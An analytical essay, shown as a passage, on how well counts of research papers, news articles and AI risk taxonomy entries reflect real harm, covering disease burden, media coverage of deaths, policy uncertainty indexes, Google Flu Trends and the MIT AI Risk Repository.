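Garg and Fetzer found that philanthropic funders target neglected burdens, companies concentrate on profitable chronic diseases, and governments fall in between. When Zhou, Garg and Fetzer left out research with philanthropic funding, the growth in responsiveness in lower-income countries shrank by nearly 40%. Philanthropic money seems to account for much of the improvement, although the researchers it supported might have found other funders without it.

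Markets affect public research as well. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues looked at papers that 23 large pharmaceutical companies wrote or funded. As they expected, these papers focused on the diseases of rich countries, but research as a whole, most of it from public institutions, had a very similar focus. Companies may be steering academics through grants, or both may be responding to the same patients and scientific opportunities.

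Prestige could explain some of the pattern in middle-income countries. Papers written there without foreign partners are cited more often when they cover diseases of rich countries, so researchers whose promotion depends on citations have a reason to choose those topics. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues call this explanation very speculative, and leading journals were no less willing to publish papers on diseases of the poor.

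Organised patients and donors may also affect research funding. In the American data, the income of charities devoted to a disease predicted its NIH funding even after Gillum and colleagues adjusted for DALYs. DALYs and charity income together explained 41% of the variation in funding. Diseases with more newspaper and television coverage also received more funding, but coverage added nothing to the prediction once the model included the other two measures.

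The best evidence that researchers choose what is easy to study comes from genetics. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of human genes, such as a gene's length and how much of its protein cells contain. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes and used it to predict the number of papers on each of the others. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, and a model using only 15 of the features was almost as accurate.

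Many of these features affect how easily scientists could study a gene with older laboratory methods. For example, a protein that is abundant in many tissues is easier to detect. When the model also included the number of papers on matching genes in animals such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87. A laboratory that already has a mutant mouse can start work on the human gene immediately.

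Research then stayed concentrated on the genes that were studied early. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, although the Human Genome Project had since identified most of the others. The model predicted NIH funding from the genes' features and the dates of the early animal research, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 items of information about links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73.

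Important genes do get more attention. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely to show signs of medical importance, such as links to human traits in large genetic surveys, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least studied. The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody followed this up until shortly before 2018.

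Ease of study and importance are hard to separate completely in this study. One of the 15 features is how well people tolerate mutations that disable the gene, which Stoeger and colleagues also use as a sign of importance. The model's predictions may therefore partly reflect good judgment by researchers. Even so, 27% of the genes had never been the main subject of a paper, although data that could support an experiment already existed for 83% of those.

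*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* examined experiments that test thousands of genes at once and found that little-studied genes are often among the hits. Researchers then leave these genes out when they write up the results, and later studies don't pick them up. A count of papers therefore misses some findings that scientists have already made.

### Whether research should follow burden

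More laboratory research may do little for patients who can't get a cheap cure that already exists. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues give the example of maternal complications, which have known treatments that don't reach everyone. They say nobody should expect a one-to-one relation between research and burden, although the comparisons so far have treated a match between papers and DALYs as the ideal.

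Hagenaars and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating the research-dependent fraction of each disease's burden, the part that only new research could relieve. They adjusted each country's burden per person for age, ranked the countries from lowest to highest, and took the value a quarter of the way up. They treated this value as the burden a country can achieve with existing knowledge. For diabetes, it was 6.3 DALYs per 1,000 people, compared with a world average of 8.4, so they classified 75% of the burden as research-dependent. Countries with higher burdens could in principle remove the remaining 25% by copying what countries with lower burdens already do.

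By this method, 48% of the world's disease burden in 2012 depended on research. The fraction was almost 100% for depression, which varies little between countries, but 2% for HIV/AIDS.

The correction can change whether a disease appears to get too little research or too much. HIV/AIDS had 2.06% of the papers and 3.36% of the total burden, so it appears to get too little. But it had only 0.15% of the research-dependent burden, and by that measure it appears to get far too much. Back and neck pain appears neglected by both measures, with 0.30% of the papers, 1.96% of the total burden and 3.69% of the research-dependent burden.

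The result for HIV/AIDS is hard to believe. Many countries have a low burden because the virus never spread widely there, and a country with a severe epidemic can't copy that. A better vaccine or a cure could still prevent much of the harm. Depression may vary little between countries because health services everywhere fail to deliver treatments that already work. The method assumes that differences in burden between countries come from how well they use medical knowledge, which isn't true for many diseases. In 2000 it even gave depression a research-dependent burden slightly larger than its total burden.

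Although the correction affects single diseases, it hardly changes the overall match between research and burden. Hagenaars and colleagues report that burden and papers share 43% of their variation with or without it. They forced their line through zero, which makes the fit look better than it is. An ordinary regression on their table gives 22% with the correction and 21% without, and leaving out the "injuries" category reduces the corrected figure to about 13%. Judging by this rough method, existing treatments don't seem to explain why research and burden match so badly.

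Even a perfect research-dependent fraction would leave out tractability. In the allocation model described earlier, a disease with a large burden and no promising leads should have fewer papers than it would if papers were allocated by DALYs alone. Hagenaars and colleagues assume that more papers eventually lead to less disease, and admit that they have no direct proof.

The burden figures are also uncertain. *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries* (Head, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared 94,074 research grants for infectious diseases with the burden of those diseases. *Global burden associated with 85 pathogens in 2019* reports that syphilis came last in that comparison, with $9 per DALY, while genital herpes was among the top two, with $3,101. It puts the burden of syphilis in 2019 at 9.5 million DALYs, with a range of 3 million to 19 million, so funding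 per DALY could vary sixfold. An error of that size couldn't explain the more than three hundredfold gap between syphilis and genital herpes, but it could easily reorder diseases in the middle of a ranking. Misclassified deaths add to the uncertainty. Medical Xpress gives the example of schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection that can destroy the kidneys, whose victims may be recorded as dying of kidney disease.

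DALYs measure only harm that has already happened, while expected harm also includes outbreaks that may never come. This is their most serious limitation for judging rare catastrophes. Furuse left Ebola and Zika out of the 2019 study because they had not yet caused enough DALYs. In the later study, Zika had significantly more papers than its burden would predict. Some of that research may have been excessive, but some was a reasonable precaution against a larger epidemic. In 2018, COVID-19 had caused no DALYs, so a funder who followed the burden figures exactly would have had little reason to pay for coronavirus research.

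## Counts of news articles compared with deaths and economic outcomes

Medical researchers turned to COVID-19 within months but hardly reacted to slower changes in disease. Newspapers can react within a day, so their article counts might follow harm more closely. Researchers have compared these counts with deaths and tested whether they predict how much companies invest and hire.

### What Americans die from and what they read about

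Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths in the United States in 2023 with that year's coverage by the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. It includes the 12 leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which accounted for 76% of all deaths. Acisu (2025), in a methods document with the same title, explains that an article counted only if it used a cause's keywords more than once. This rule excluded most obituaries that name a cause of death in passing, and often halved the number of articles.

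These are some of the results for the New York Times. The figure for its terrorism coverage comes from *What do we die of?* (2025), a report on the study in the Catalan newspaper *Ara*.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of articles | Articles relative to deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 0.1 |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 0.15 |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| Homicide | under 1% | 43% | 43 |
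| Terrorism | under 0.001% | 18% | 18,240 |

The last column is the share of articles divided by the share of deaths. The ratio is so high for terrorism because terrorists killed only 16 people in the United States that year. With the same coverage, it would have been twice as high if they had killed eight people, and infinite if they had killed none. If they had killed 3,000, about as many as in 2001, it would have been about 140.

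Rounding also affects the ratio when the numbers are this small. Sixteen deaths are 0.00068% of the total, which gives a ratio of about 26,000. The published figure of 18,240 seems to come from rounding the share of deaths up to 0.001% before dividing. Media Cloud's *Does the News Reflect What we die from?* (2025), a summary by the organisation whose database supplied the articles, puts the ratio at nearly 4,000. The exact ratio therefore means very little, although terrorism clearly gets far more coverage per death than heart disease.

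The article and death counts also don't cover the same events. As Acisu notes, the terrorism count includes articles about foreign conflicts, while the deaths are American. The 2023 count presumably included much of the reporting on Hamas's attack on Israel and the war that followed. The keywords for homicide include "shooting", "execution" and "killing", which war reporters also use. Acisu thinks the remaining false matches occur at similar rates for all causes, which seems optimistic.

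Still, these problems can't explain heart disease's low share of coverage. Removing all the terrorism articles and half of the homicide articles would raise it from 2.8% to only about 4.6%.

The three outlets' coverage was much more similar to each other's than to the death statistics, although Fox News gave somewhat more of its coverage to homicide (52%) and the New York Times gave more to terrorism. Acisu got similar results from a collection of more than 200 American news sources, so the pattern is not explained by the taste of a few editors or one political side. But these outlets' coverage is highly correlated because they report the same events for similar readers, so their agreement adds little evidence that homicide is a bigger danger than cancer.

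Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic introduced this kind of comparison in 1979, using two local newspapers. According to *Charting Death*, a later project on the same question, they found about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases combined, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long. *Charting Death* also quotes them as saying that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide. That can't be right, because it would mean about 19 million deaths from disease a year, and the true ratio was nearer 100.

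Later studies mostly agree with the earlier ones. In *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (2020), Pilar, Eyler and colleagues ranked underlying causes such as tobacco, poor diet and firearms by deaths and by media mentions, and found a rank correlation of −0.02. Tobacco caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017 but had the fewest mentions. A second news database gave somewhat different results, so the choice of database also matters.

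Coverage may follow deaths more closely if the analyst compares only diseases. *Online health information*, an analysis of newspaper articles about health websites, supports an earlier suggestion that the deadliest diseases get the most coverage. But those articles mentioned diabetes more often than any other illness, although it kills far fewer people than heart disease.

### News and harm

The usual reply to comparing coverage with deaths is that newspapers report what is new. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. Nieman Lab (2019) published this reply to an earlier version of the comparison, asking how much anyone can say about kidney disease to readers who expect updates by the minute. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) makes the same point about the new study. Our World in Data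 largely accepts this point and doesn't think coverage should match deaths exactly. It worries that readers will mistake the news for a representative picture of the world, although Pachur found that people's estimates of how many die from each cause seem less distorted than the coverage.

Deaths are also an incomplete measure of harm. Murder victims are often young, so on average they lose more years of life than people who die of heart disease. A terrorist attack can frighten millions of people or start a war.

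Some coverage also concerns harm that people managed to prevent. *It Takes Two to Tango*, a paper on vaccination news in Israel, cites a study by Bomlitz and Brezis of American media in 2003. The media published over 100,000 reports on the respiratory disease SARS and bioterrorism, which together killed fewer than a dozen people. They published far fewer on smoking and physical inactivity, which killed more than a million. As with Zika, the deaths understate the expected harm, because SARS could have spread much further if health authorities hadn't contained it. The coverage was therefore less disproportionate than it looks from deaths alone.

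These replies are a good defence of journalists, but not of using article counts to measure how important a risk is. An editor may be right to run a story on an unusual murder and none on diabetes. But an analyst who ranks the two dangers by number of articles will mostly be ranking them by how often they produce something new to report.

### An index of policy uncertainty

The best argument for counting news articles comes from economics. Companies may put off investing or hiring when they don't know what taxes or regulations to expect, but nobody can observe this uncertainty directly. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) estimated it by counting newspaper articles.

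"Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty" counts the articles published each month in ten American newspapers that contain "economic" or "economy", "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and at least one policy term such as "Congress", "deficit" or "regulation". It divides each newspaper's count by the total number of articles in that newspaper that month, because the total changes over time. It then divides each newspaper's series by its standard deviation, so that newspapers with large swings don't dominate, and averages the ten series. The result is rescaled so that its mean for 1985–2009 is 100. A value of 150 therefore means that such articles were about 50% more common than their average in those years.

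The index doesn't always rise with the amount of political news. A larger news archive contains more than 8,000 articles about the partial federal government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996. Only 1% of those articles mention both the economy and uncertainty, and the index had no large spike during the shutdowns.

Baker and colleagues checked the method by having students read 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012, using a 65-page guide to decide which ones discussed policy uncertainty. The researchers used these judgments to choose the policy terms, testing about 32,000 combinations to find the one with the lowest total rate of false matches and misses. They left out "tax" because it matched too many irrelevant articles, such as one on tax-exempt securities. An index based on the students' judgments correlated with the computer's index at 0.86 by quarter and 0.93 by year. The students read only articles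 that contained the economy and uncertainty terms, so they couldn't identify articles that expressed uncertainty in other words.

Newspapers' political slant made little difference. Baker and colleagues built separate indexes from the five most Republican and the five most Democratic newspapers, and the two had a correlation of 0.92. Months can still be compared if one newspaper always publishes more articles about a risk than another, as long as both publish more at the same times.

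### What the index predicts

If the index measures something real, companies that depend heavily on government should react most when it rises. Baker and colleagues tested this with data on thousands of American companies, comparing firms in the same period so that a general recession alone couldn't produce the result. The index rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012. For a company that makes a quarter of its sales to the federal government, their estimates imply that a rise of this size cuts the quarterly investment rate by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the median rate. They also imply a one-time drop of 4.6 percentage points in yearly employment growth, which averaged 3.4%.

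Across the American economy, a rise in the count of news articles as large as the one from 2005–2006 to 2011–2012 comes before falls of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. In data from 12 countries, industrial production similarly falls by about 1% and unemployment rises by about a quarter of a percentage point.

These estimates don't prove that uncertainty causes the falls. Governments change policy when they expect trouble, and journalists write about uncertainty when the economy is doing badly. When Baker and colleagues added a survey of consumer confidence to their model, the predicted fall in industrial production shrank by a third to a half. They accept that the index may partly summarise bad news that other economic data miss, although the company results make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. An analyst who only wants a warning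 signal can use the index whether or not uncertainty causes the falls.

Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello used the same approach in 2022 to measure geopolitical risk, meaning wars, terrorism and tension between states. Their index is the share of newspaper articles that mention adverse geopolitical events or threats of them, and they also checked it against human readings. The index peaks around the two world wars, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Higher values are followed by lower investment and employment, and investment falls most in the industries most exposed to geopolitical risk.

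They also built separate series for threats and for actual events, and found that both predict economic harm, so articles about a war that hasn't started can contain useful information. But predicting economic harm doesn't establish that a possible war becomes twice as likely when the number of articles about it doubles. BBVA Research's *Geopolitical risk and economic policy uncertainty* (2025) explains that such indexes assume more coverage of an issue means more uncertainty about it.

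### Problems with the keywords

In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (2020), Keith, O'Connor and colleagues tested whether the policy index depends on its method of counting. They trained a simple language classifier on articles that the original readers had labelled. On new articles, the classifier agreed with the readers 76% of the time, compared with 70% for the keywords. But when they applied both methods to New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, the resulting indexes had a correlation of only 0.38.

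This is a serious warning because both methods are supposed to measure the same thing, but the classifier may be part of the problem. It was trained only on articles that already mentioned the economy and uncertainty, and its estimate of the share of articles about policy uncertainty was 20% or 40%, depending on how Keith and colleagues added up its predictions. In the ten newspapers that Baker and colleagues use, only 0.5% of articles contain terms for both the economy and uncertainty.

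A single newspaper is also a noisy source. Keith and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between the keyword index for the New York Times alone and the official index for ten papers. The official index follows the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect share prices to swing, much more closely than the New York Times index does.

Human readers are also an imperfect standard. When two or more of the original readers labelled the same article, they agreed 80% of the time. Keith and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement arises because an article may mention a recession and a new government without making clear whether one made the other harder to predict.

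A new Polish version of the index shows how much the choice of search terms can affect the result. Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang (2026), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*, revised their list of terms several times, which cut the share of matching articles from 8.9% to 1.2%. With the final list, human reviewers agreed that 70.2% of the matching articles they checked were about policy uncertainty. Landowska and colleagues also corrected for newspaper archives that begin in different years, because adding a newspaper that writes more about uncertainty can make the index jump when nothing has happened. They dropped one newspaper for this reason.

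Language models may solve part of the keyword problem. Iacoviello and Tong (2026) explain in *The AI-GPR Index* that keyword matching makes it hard to identify what "war" means in an article. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the geopolitical risk in each of about 5 million articles from 1960 to 2025. This reduces false matches, but the new index still depends on what three American newspapers chose to print.

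### Google Flu Trends

A count can also work well for years and then fail. In 2008 Google began to estimate flu levels in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. Its researchers had compared 50 million common searches with official figures on the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 searches that together fit those figures best. On official figures they had held back for testing, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97, and Google could produce its estimates one to two weeks before the official figures were available.

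The service then underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, which came outside the normal flu season. Google revised the model, and it began to overestimate flu. David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

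Lazer and colleagues blamed the model's errors on two main problems. First, with 50 million searches to choose from and only 1,152 official data points to match, some searches were bound to fit by chance. The developers had already removed terms about high school basketball, which is played in winter, but the model was still partly detecting winter rather than flu. Second, Google had changed its search engine to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. This probably led more people to search for flu when they didn't have it. Heavy press coverage of the 2012–13 flu season may have had the same effect.

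A simple projection from two-week-old official figures was more accurate than Google's estimates, and combining the two was more accurate still. So the searches contained information about changes in flu, but estimates based on them had to be continually corrected with data from doctors.

### Changes over time and differences between risks

News counts are a poor way to compare different risks and a better way to follow one risk over time, and a simple model helps to explain why. Suppose the number of articles about a risk is *k* · *H*, where *H* is the harm it does in some period and *k* is the number of articles per unit of harm. An analyst who compares two risks needs *k* to be the same for both, but one who follows a single risk over time needs only that its *k* stays roughly constant.

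The first condition does not hold for news coverage of causes of death. Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes a study by Calvin Isch of 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, but 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Measured in articles per death, *k* was therefore more than 11,000 times higher for terrorism than for heart disease.

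Even within economics, ranking topics by how often they are mentioned gives different results depending on the source. Baker and colleagues compared newspapers with the Beige Book, a regular report in which the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, summarises what businesses tell it. Mentions of policy uncertainty in the two sources were moderately correlated over time (0.54). But uncertainty about monetary policy came up in more than a quarter of the newspaper articles and almost never in the Beige Book.

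The second condition sometimes holds. In *Death and the Media*, Costa and Kahn studied newspaper coverage of typhoid in the decades around 1900, when cities were cleaning up their water and deaths fell dramatically. Newspapers wrote more about typhoid when the government announced more deaths from it, but they reacted more strongly to unexpected rises than to unexpected falls. Economic news has a similar bias. Of the articles that Baker's readers judged to be about policy uncertainty, only 5% mainly discussed a decline in it. A rising count may therefore be a better sign that a danger is growing than a falling or steady count is that it is shrinking.

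The main evidence against relying on changes over time comes from Isch's own results in *Death in the news*, where changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. The number of articles about Alzheimer's disease followed a similar trend to deaths from it, but the number about cancer had no visible connection with cancer deaths. One reason may be that deaths from most chronic diseases change slowly, so nearly all the change in the number of articles comes from other things, such as a celebrity's diagnosis or a new drug. Typhoid deaths and policy uncertainty vary much more, so they can explain more of the change in coverage.

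So a change in a count is useful evidence only if the harm can change a lot and the analyst has some reason to think that *k* hasn't changed. She can keep the same newspapers and search terms, divide by the total number of articles, and regularly check the count against an independent measure, as Google's engineers could have done with the figures from doctors. Independent checks are hard for new technologies. For example, an AI incident database built from news reports can grow because AI does more damage or because editors have become more interested in it.

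Even a reliable trend in article counts can't be used to rank risks. If articles about shark attacks double because deaths from them have risen from one a year to two, the count reflects the change accurately, but sharks still kill far fewer people than heart disease.

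## Counts of AI risks in frameworks, papers and policy documents

Analysts can check newspaper coverage of a disease against death certificates, but they have no similar check for most AI risks. The worst harms haven't happened, and others, such as a hiring program that rejects people unfairly, often leave no record. Several teams have counted AI risks in published classifications, conference papers, laws and company policies, and the risks rank very differently depending on the kind of document.

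### The AI Risk Repository

The most thorough count of published classifications is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at MIT and several partner organisations opened in August 2024. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain how they built it. They revise the paper as the database grows, and the April 2025 version, which covers 65 documents, has the fullest figures.

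The team looked for documents that propose a classification of AI risks across many industries and places. In April 2024 they searched Scopus and seven preprint collections for English-language texts that combined a term for AI with a term such as "framework" or "review" and a term such as "risk" or "harm". Together with references and expert suggestions, this gave 17,288 records. Two reviewers used a program that learns from their decisions and moves promising records up the list, and they stopped when 50 records in a row were irrelevant. One of four papers they already knew to be important was still thousands of places down the list because of a bug. After they switched to a different model, it moved up almost at once. They screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

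Only 21 of the 43 documents came from the database search. Another 13 came from following references, and experts suggested nine. The team added 22 more documents by March 2025 and another nine by December, all from recommendations. Recommendations therefore account for 40 of the 74 documents in the latest version.

One reviewer copied the risks out of each document, keeping the original wording. Another assigned each risk to one of 24 subdomains, grouped into seven domains, and chose the most relevant subdomain if several fitted. The team collected 1,612 entries from the 65 documents and could classify 87% of them. Two documents contained no risks that the reviewers could classify, so the document shares are percentages of the other 63.

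These are the shares for half of the subdomains in the 2025 version:

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of listed risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Compromise of privacy | 59% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 9% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 6% |
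| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 7% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 4% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 25% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

In March 2026 the team published a journal version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which covers 74 documents and 1,725 entries. The share for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, rose from 5% to 7%. The share for AI welfare, the possibility that people mistreat AI systems capable of suffering, stayed at 3%. The average framework still covered only eight of the 24 subdomains.

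The journal version refers at one point to 1,725 "distinct risks", which is misleading because the entries come from different documents that often describe the same danger. A privacy leak listed in 37 documents accounts for at least 37 entries.

### Entries or documents

The risks rank quite differently in the table's two columns. Toxic content, such as hate speech and pornography, has the second-largest share of listed risks but ranks joint fourteenth by the share of documents that mention it. A document that lists insults, violent images and sexual material separately adds three to the count of risks but only one to the count of documents.

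Whether multi-agent risks rank above competitive dynamics (companies or countries racing to develop AI and neglecting safety) depends on whether we count entries or documents. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of entries and competitive dynamics 1%, but competitive dynamics appear in 21% of documents and multi-agent risks in 5%. All the entries for multi-agent risks in the 2025 version come from three documents, one of which is a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues solely about these risks.

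A few long lists can strongly affect the share of entries. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first 43 documents supplied about 770 entries, or 18 each, while the nine documents added in April 2025 supplied about 600, or 67 each. Those nine, out of 65 documents in total, therefore account for more than a third of the entries.

Document share counts each document at most once per subdomain, but it is still a rough measure. Each of the 63 documents is worth 1.6 percentage points. The privacy, weapons and robustness subdomains rank second, third and fourth, but they are each only one document apart, so their order isn't meaningful. Discrimination, at 63%, is 24 documents ahead of dangerous capabilities, at 25%, and a few odd decisions couldn't produce a gap that large.

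### Which documents get in

Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that focus on a single category of risk, a rule they added after registering their study plan. The rule favours risks that appear in long lists over risks with their own literature. A hundred papers on biological weapons would add nothing to the count for the weapons subdomain, but a general taxonomy with one sentence about weapons would add a document. It makes sense to exclude such papers from a catalogue of classifications, but the share of documents mentioning a risk therefore doesn't measure how much work has been done on it.

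The counts also depend on what the documents are about. Of the 65, 11 are about large language models and nine about generative AI, while 26 don't define the type of AI they cover. A collection with this many documents about chatbots will probably contain more about offensive text and less about robots. Slattery and colleagues similarly suggest that AI agents deserve more attention than existing frameworks give them.

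Shares can also change when new documents enter the collection. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, competitive dynamics appeared in 12% of the documents in the first version. By April 2025 the figure was 21%. These percentages correspond to five of the original documents and 13 of the larger set. If the old codes stayed the same, eight of the 22 new documents (36%) mentioned the risk, three times the original rate.

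The change partly reflects the difference between what a database search finds and what experts recommend. Some of the newly added documents that mention an AI race are from 2022 and 2023, and were already public when the team ran its search. Some authors probably also became more worried about the risk.

The documents also aren't independent. Three of them have the same first author, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind. Her 2021 and 2022 taxonomies cover the same 13 subdomains, and her 2023 taxonomy adds two more. Counting the three as one document would barely change the totals. The share for discrimination would fall from 63% to 62% and for toxic content from 33% to 31%, while the share for misalignment (AI pursuing its own goals) would rise from 48% to 49%.

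Less obvious copying could matter more. Of the 65 documents, 20 are narrative reviews and seven are systematic reviews, so at least 27 were compiled largely from earlier literature. Another 25 don't describe their method in any detail. If the errors in any two documents had a correlation of 0.3, all 65 together would carry about as much information as three independent documents.

Only eight of the 65 documents define "risk". Most of those eight define it as some combination of probability and severity, as in expected harm, but a reader can't assume that the items listed in the other 57 are risks in the same sense.

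### Categories and coders

Slattery and colleagues based their categories on Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, partly because it and her related papers were among the most cited in their collection, and changed it whenever entries didn't fit. None of the taxonomy's six risk areas covered an AI system that pursues its own goals. The team added a seventh domain for system safety, failures and limitations, which now contains the most entries of any domain, 26% of the total. An analyst who had kept the original six areas would have left out many of those entries or scattered them among other topics.

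A category can also be missing because nobody has thought of it yet. The first version of the Repository had 23 subdomains, but none for multi-agent risks. If an earlier document discussed those risks, its entries would have been filed under other subdomains.

Domains with more subdomains appear in a larger share of documents. Socioeconomic and environmental harm (76% of documents) and system safety (75%) have six subdomains each. Malicious use (71%) and discrimination (70%) have three each. Privacy and security (68%), human-computer interaction (49%) and misinformation (46%) have two each.

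One reason may be that documents can qualify for a broad category in more ways. Socioeconomic and environmental harm covers inequality, a lack of regulation and the electricity that data centres use. None of its subdomains appears in more than 41% of documents, but a document counts if it mentions any one of them. The causation could also run the other way, since a subject that many people write about tends to get divided more finely. In either case, although 76% of documents mention socioeconomic and environmental harm and 46% mention misinformation, this doesn't show that authors worry more about the first. The misinformation domain also excludes deliberate disinformation, which the team put under malicious use.

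The weapons subdomain has the same problem on a smaller scale. It combines computer viruses, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, which differ enormously in how many people they could kill. We can't work out from its 57% share how many documents mention a pandemic.

Even with fixed categories, a reviewer has to decide where each entry belongs. The reviewer might file a warning that AI could help develop weapons under weapons, because a person could misuse the system, or under dangerous capabilities, whose definition also includes weapons development. Slattery and colleagues note that some authors use "privacy" when discussing models that leak personal data, while others use it to mean freedom from government surveillance, which has a different subdomain.

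Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk, so they couldn't measure how often a second reviewer working separately would have chosen differently. They did check agreement when screening titles and abstracts, and two people agreed on 21 of 23 trial records. In the journal version, they say they haven't tested whether outsiders can use the categories reliably. Subdomains next to each other in the ranking often differ by only one document, so a single different coding decision could swap them.

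The wording of the source documents can also affect the results. Slattery and colleagues recorded whether each entry attributes a risk to people or to an AI system. In the first version, 51% of risks were attributed to AI systems and 34% to humans, but by 2025 the figures were 41% and 39%. They warn that some authors probably blame developers for bias but write sentences such as "the model generates…", which the reviewer had to code as a risk caused by AI.

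### What the Repository's authors infer

Slattery and colleagues write that their database "does not convey the impact or likelihood of risks" and that they don't endorse a risk's significance by including it. They describe the database as a catalogue. Discrimination appears in the most documents, but they don't conclude from this that it is the most serious AI risk.

They are less cautious about the risks mentioned least often. Part of their aim is to find gaps, and they write in the 2025 version that several areas, including AI agents and the welfare of AI systems, seem underexplored relative to their importance. Peter Slattery told MIT CSAIL he worried that decision-makers who rely on incomplete overviews might develop "collective blind spots". Neil Thompson, another lead researcher, said the team should notice if everyone focused on one risk while overlooking "others of similar importance".

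Thompson's condition is the right one, but the database doesn't show when it is met. AI welfare appears in only two of the 63 documents, which doesn't by itself show that it is neglected. The journal version gives a separate reason for paying attention to it, which is that nobody can yet confidently rule out that increasingly advanced systems might be sentient. That reason would be no stronger or weaker if 20 documents had mentioned the subject.

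The Repository is more convincing as a checklist. Even the broadest framework in the 2025 version covers only 19 of the 24 subdomains, so an auditor who relied on any single framework would miss at least five. She can benefit from seeing what her list is missing without knowing which risks are most harmful. For this use, a risk only has to appear in at least one document, and it hardly matters whether 3% or 63% of documents mention it.

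The journal version also compares the 13% of entries about risks that arise before a system's release with the 62% about risks that arise afterwards. Slattery and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on the later stage could hide threats from development itself. They add that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which they didn't study.

### Papers at AI conferences

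Research papers show which risks people work on, rather than which ones they list in frameworks. Two studies from 2026 counted papers at the main AI conferences, and both concluded that researchers neglect something important.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on various risks. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety, but only ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. They found only two papers on addiction to AI assistants and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the task for them.

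This is strong evidence that technical researchers rarely study these problems. A keyword search of abstracts will miss some relevant papers, but even if it missed nine out of ten, the true number would be 100 out of 18,000. It isn't evidence that researchers in general ignore these problems. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that other academics and the media have given them considerable attention.

In the Repository, overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, appears in 32% of the documents, and loss of human agency, which includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled", appears in 33%. Both are almost absent from the conference papers. Adding overreliance to a taxonomy takes one sentence, but a conference paper on it may require months of experiments with people, which most authors at these conferences are not trained to do.

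Misinformation, by contrast, is the least common domain in the Repository, but Chalkidis and Søgaard found that false information was a leading safety topic at the conferences, along with discrimination and hate speech. This is partly because they count deliberate disinformation and factual errors together. But companies also want models that get facts right because customers do, and researchers can test factual accuracy with a list of questions and answers.

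Chalkidis and Søgaard rely on studies of harm, rather than on their count, to show that deskilling and addiction matter. In one study, doctors who had become used to AI assistance got worse at examining patients' bowels. In another, 52 people wrote software, and those with access to AI understood the code less well and were worse at debugging it. In a third, which followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks, those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, though loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

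These studies make the claim of neglect much more plausible than the count alone would. The research is still at an early stage, and Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that there are no good data on how common AI addiction is. Some of the reasons they suggest for the shortage of papers also affect how much another researcher could achieve. Companies have no financial interest in getting people to use their products less, which strengthens the case for outside research. But these harms are hard to identify early, and researchers may have to follow a user over many conversations, which could slow progress.

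In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) studied how AI safety research treats racism, particularly harm to Black people. They covered 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences, three of which specialise in ethics. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

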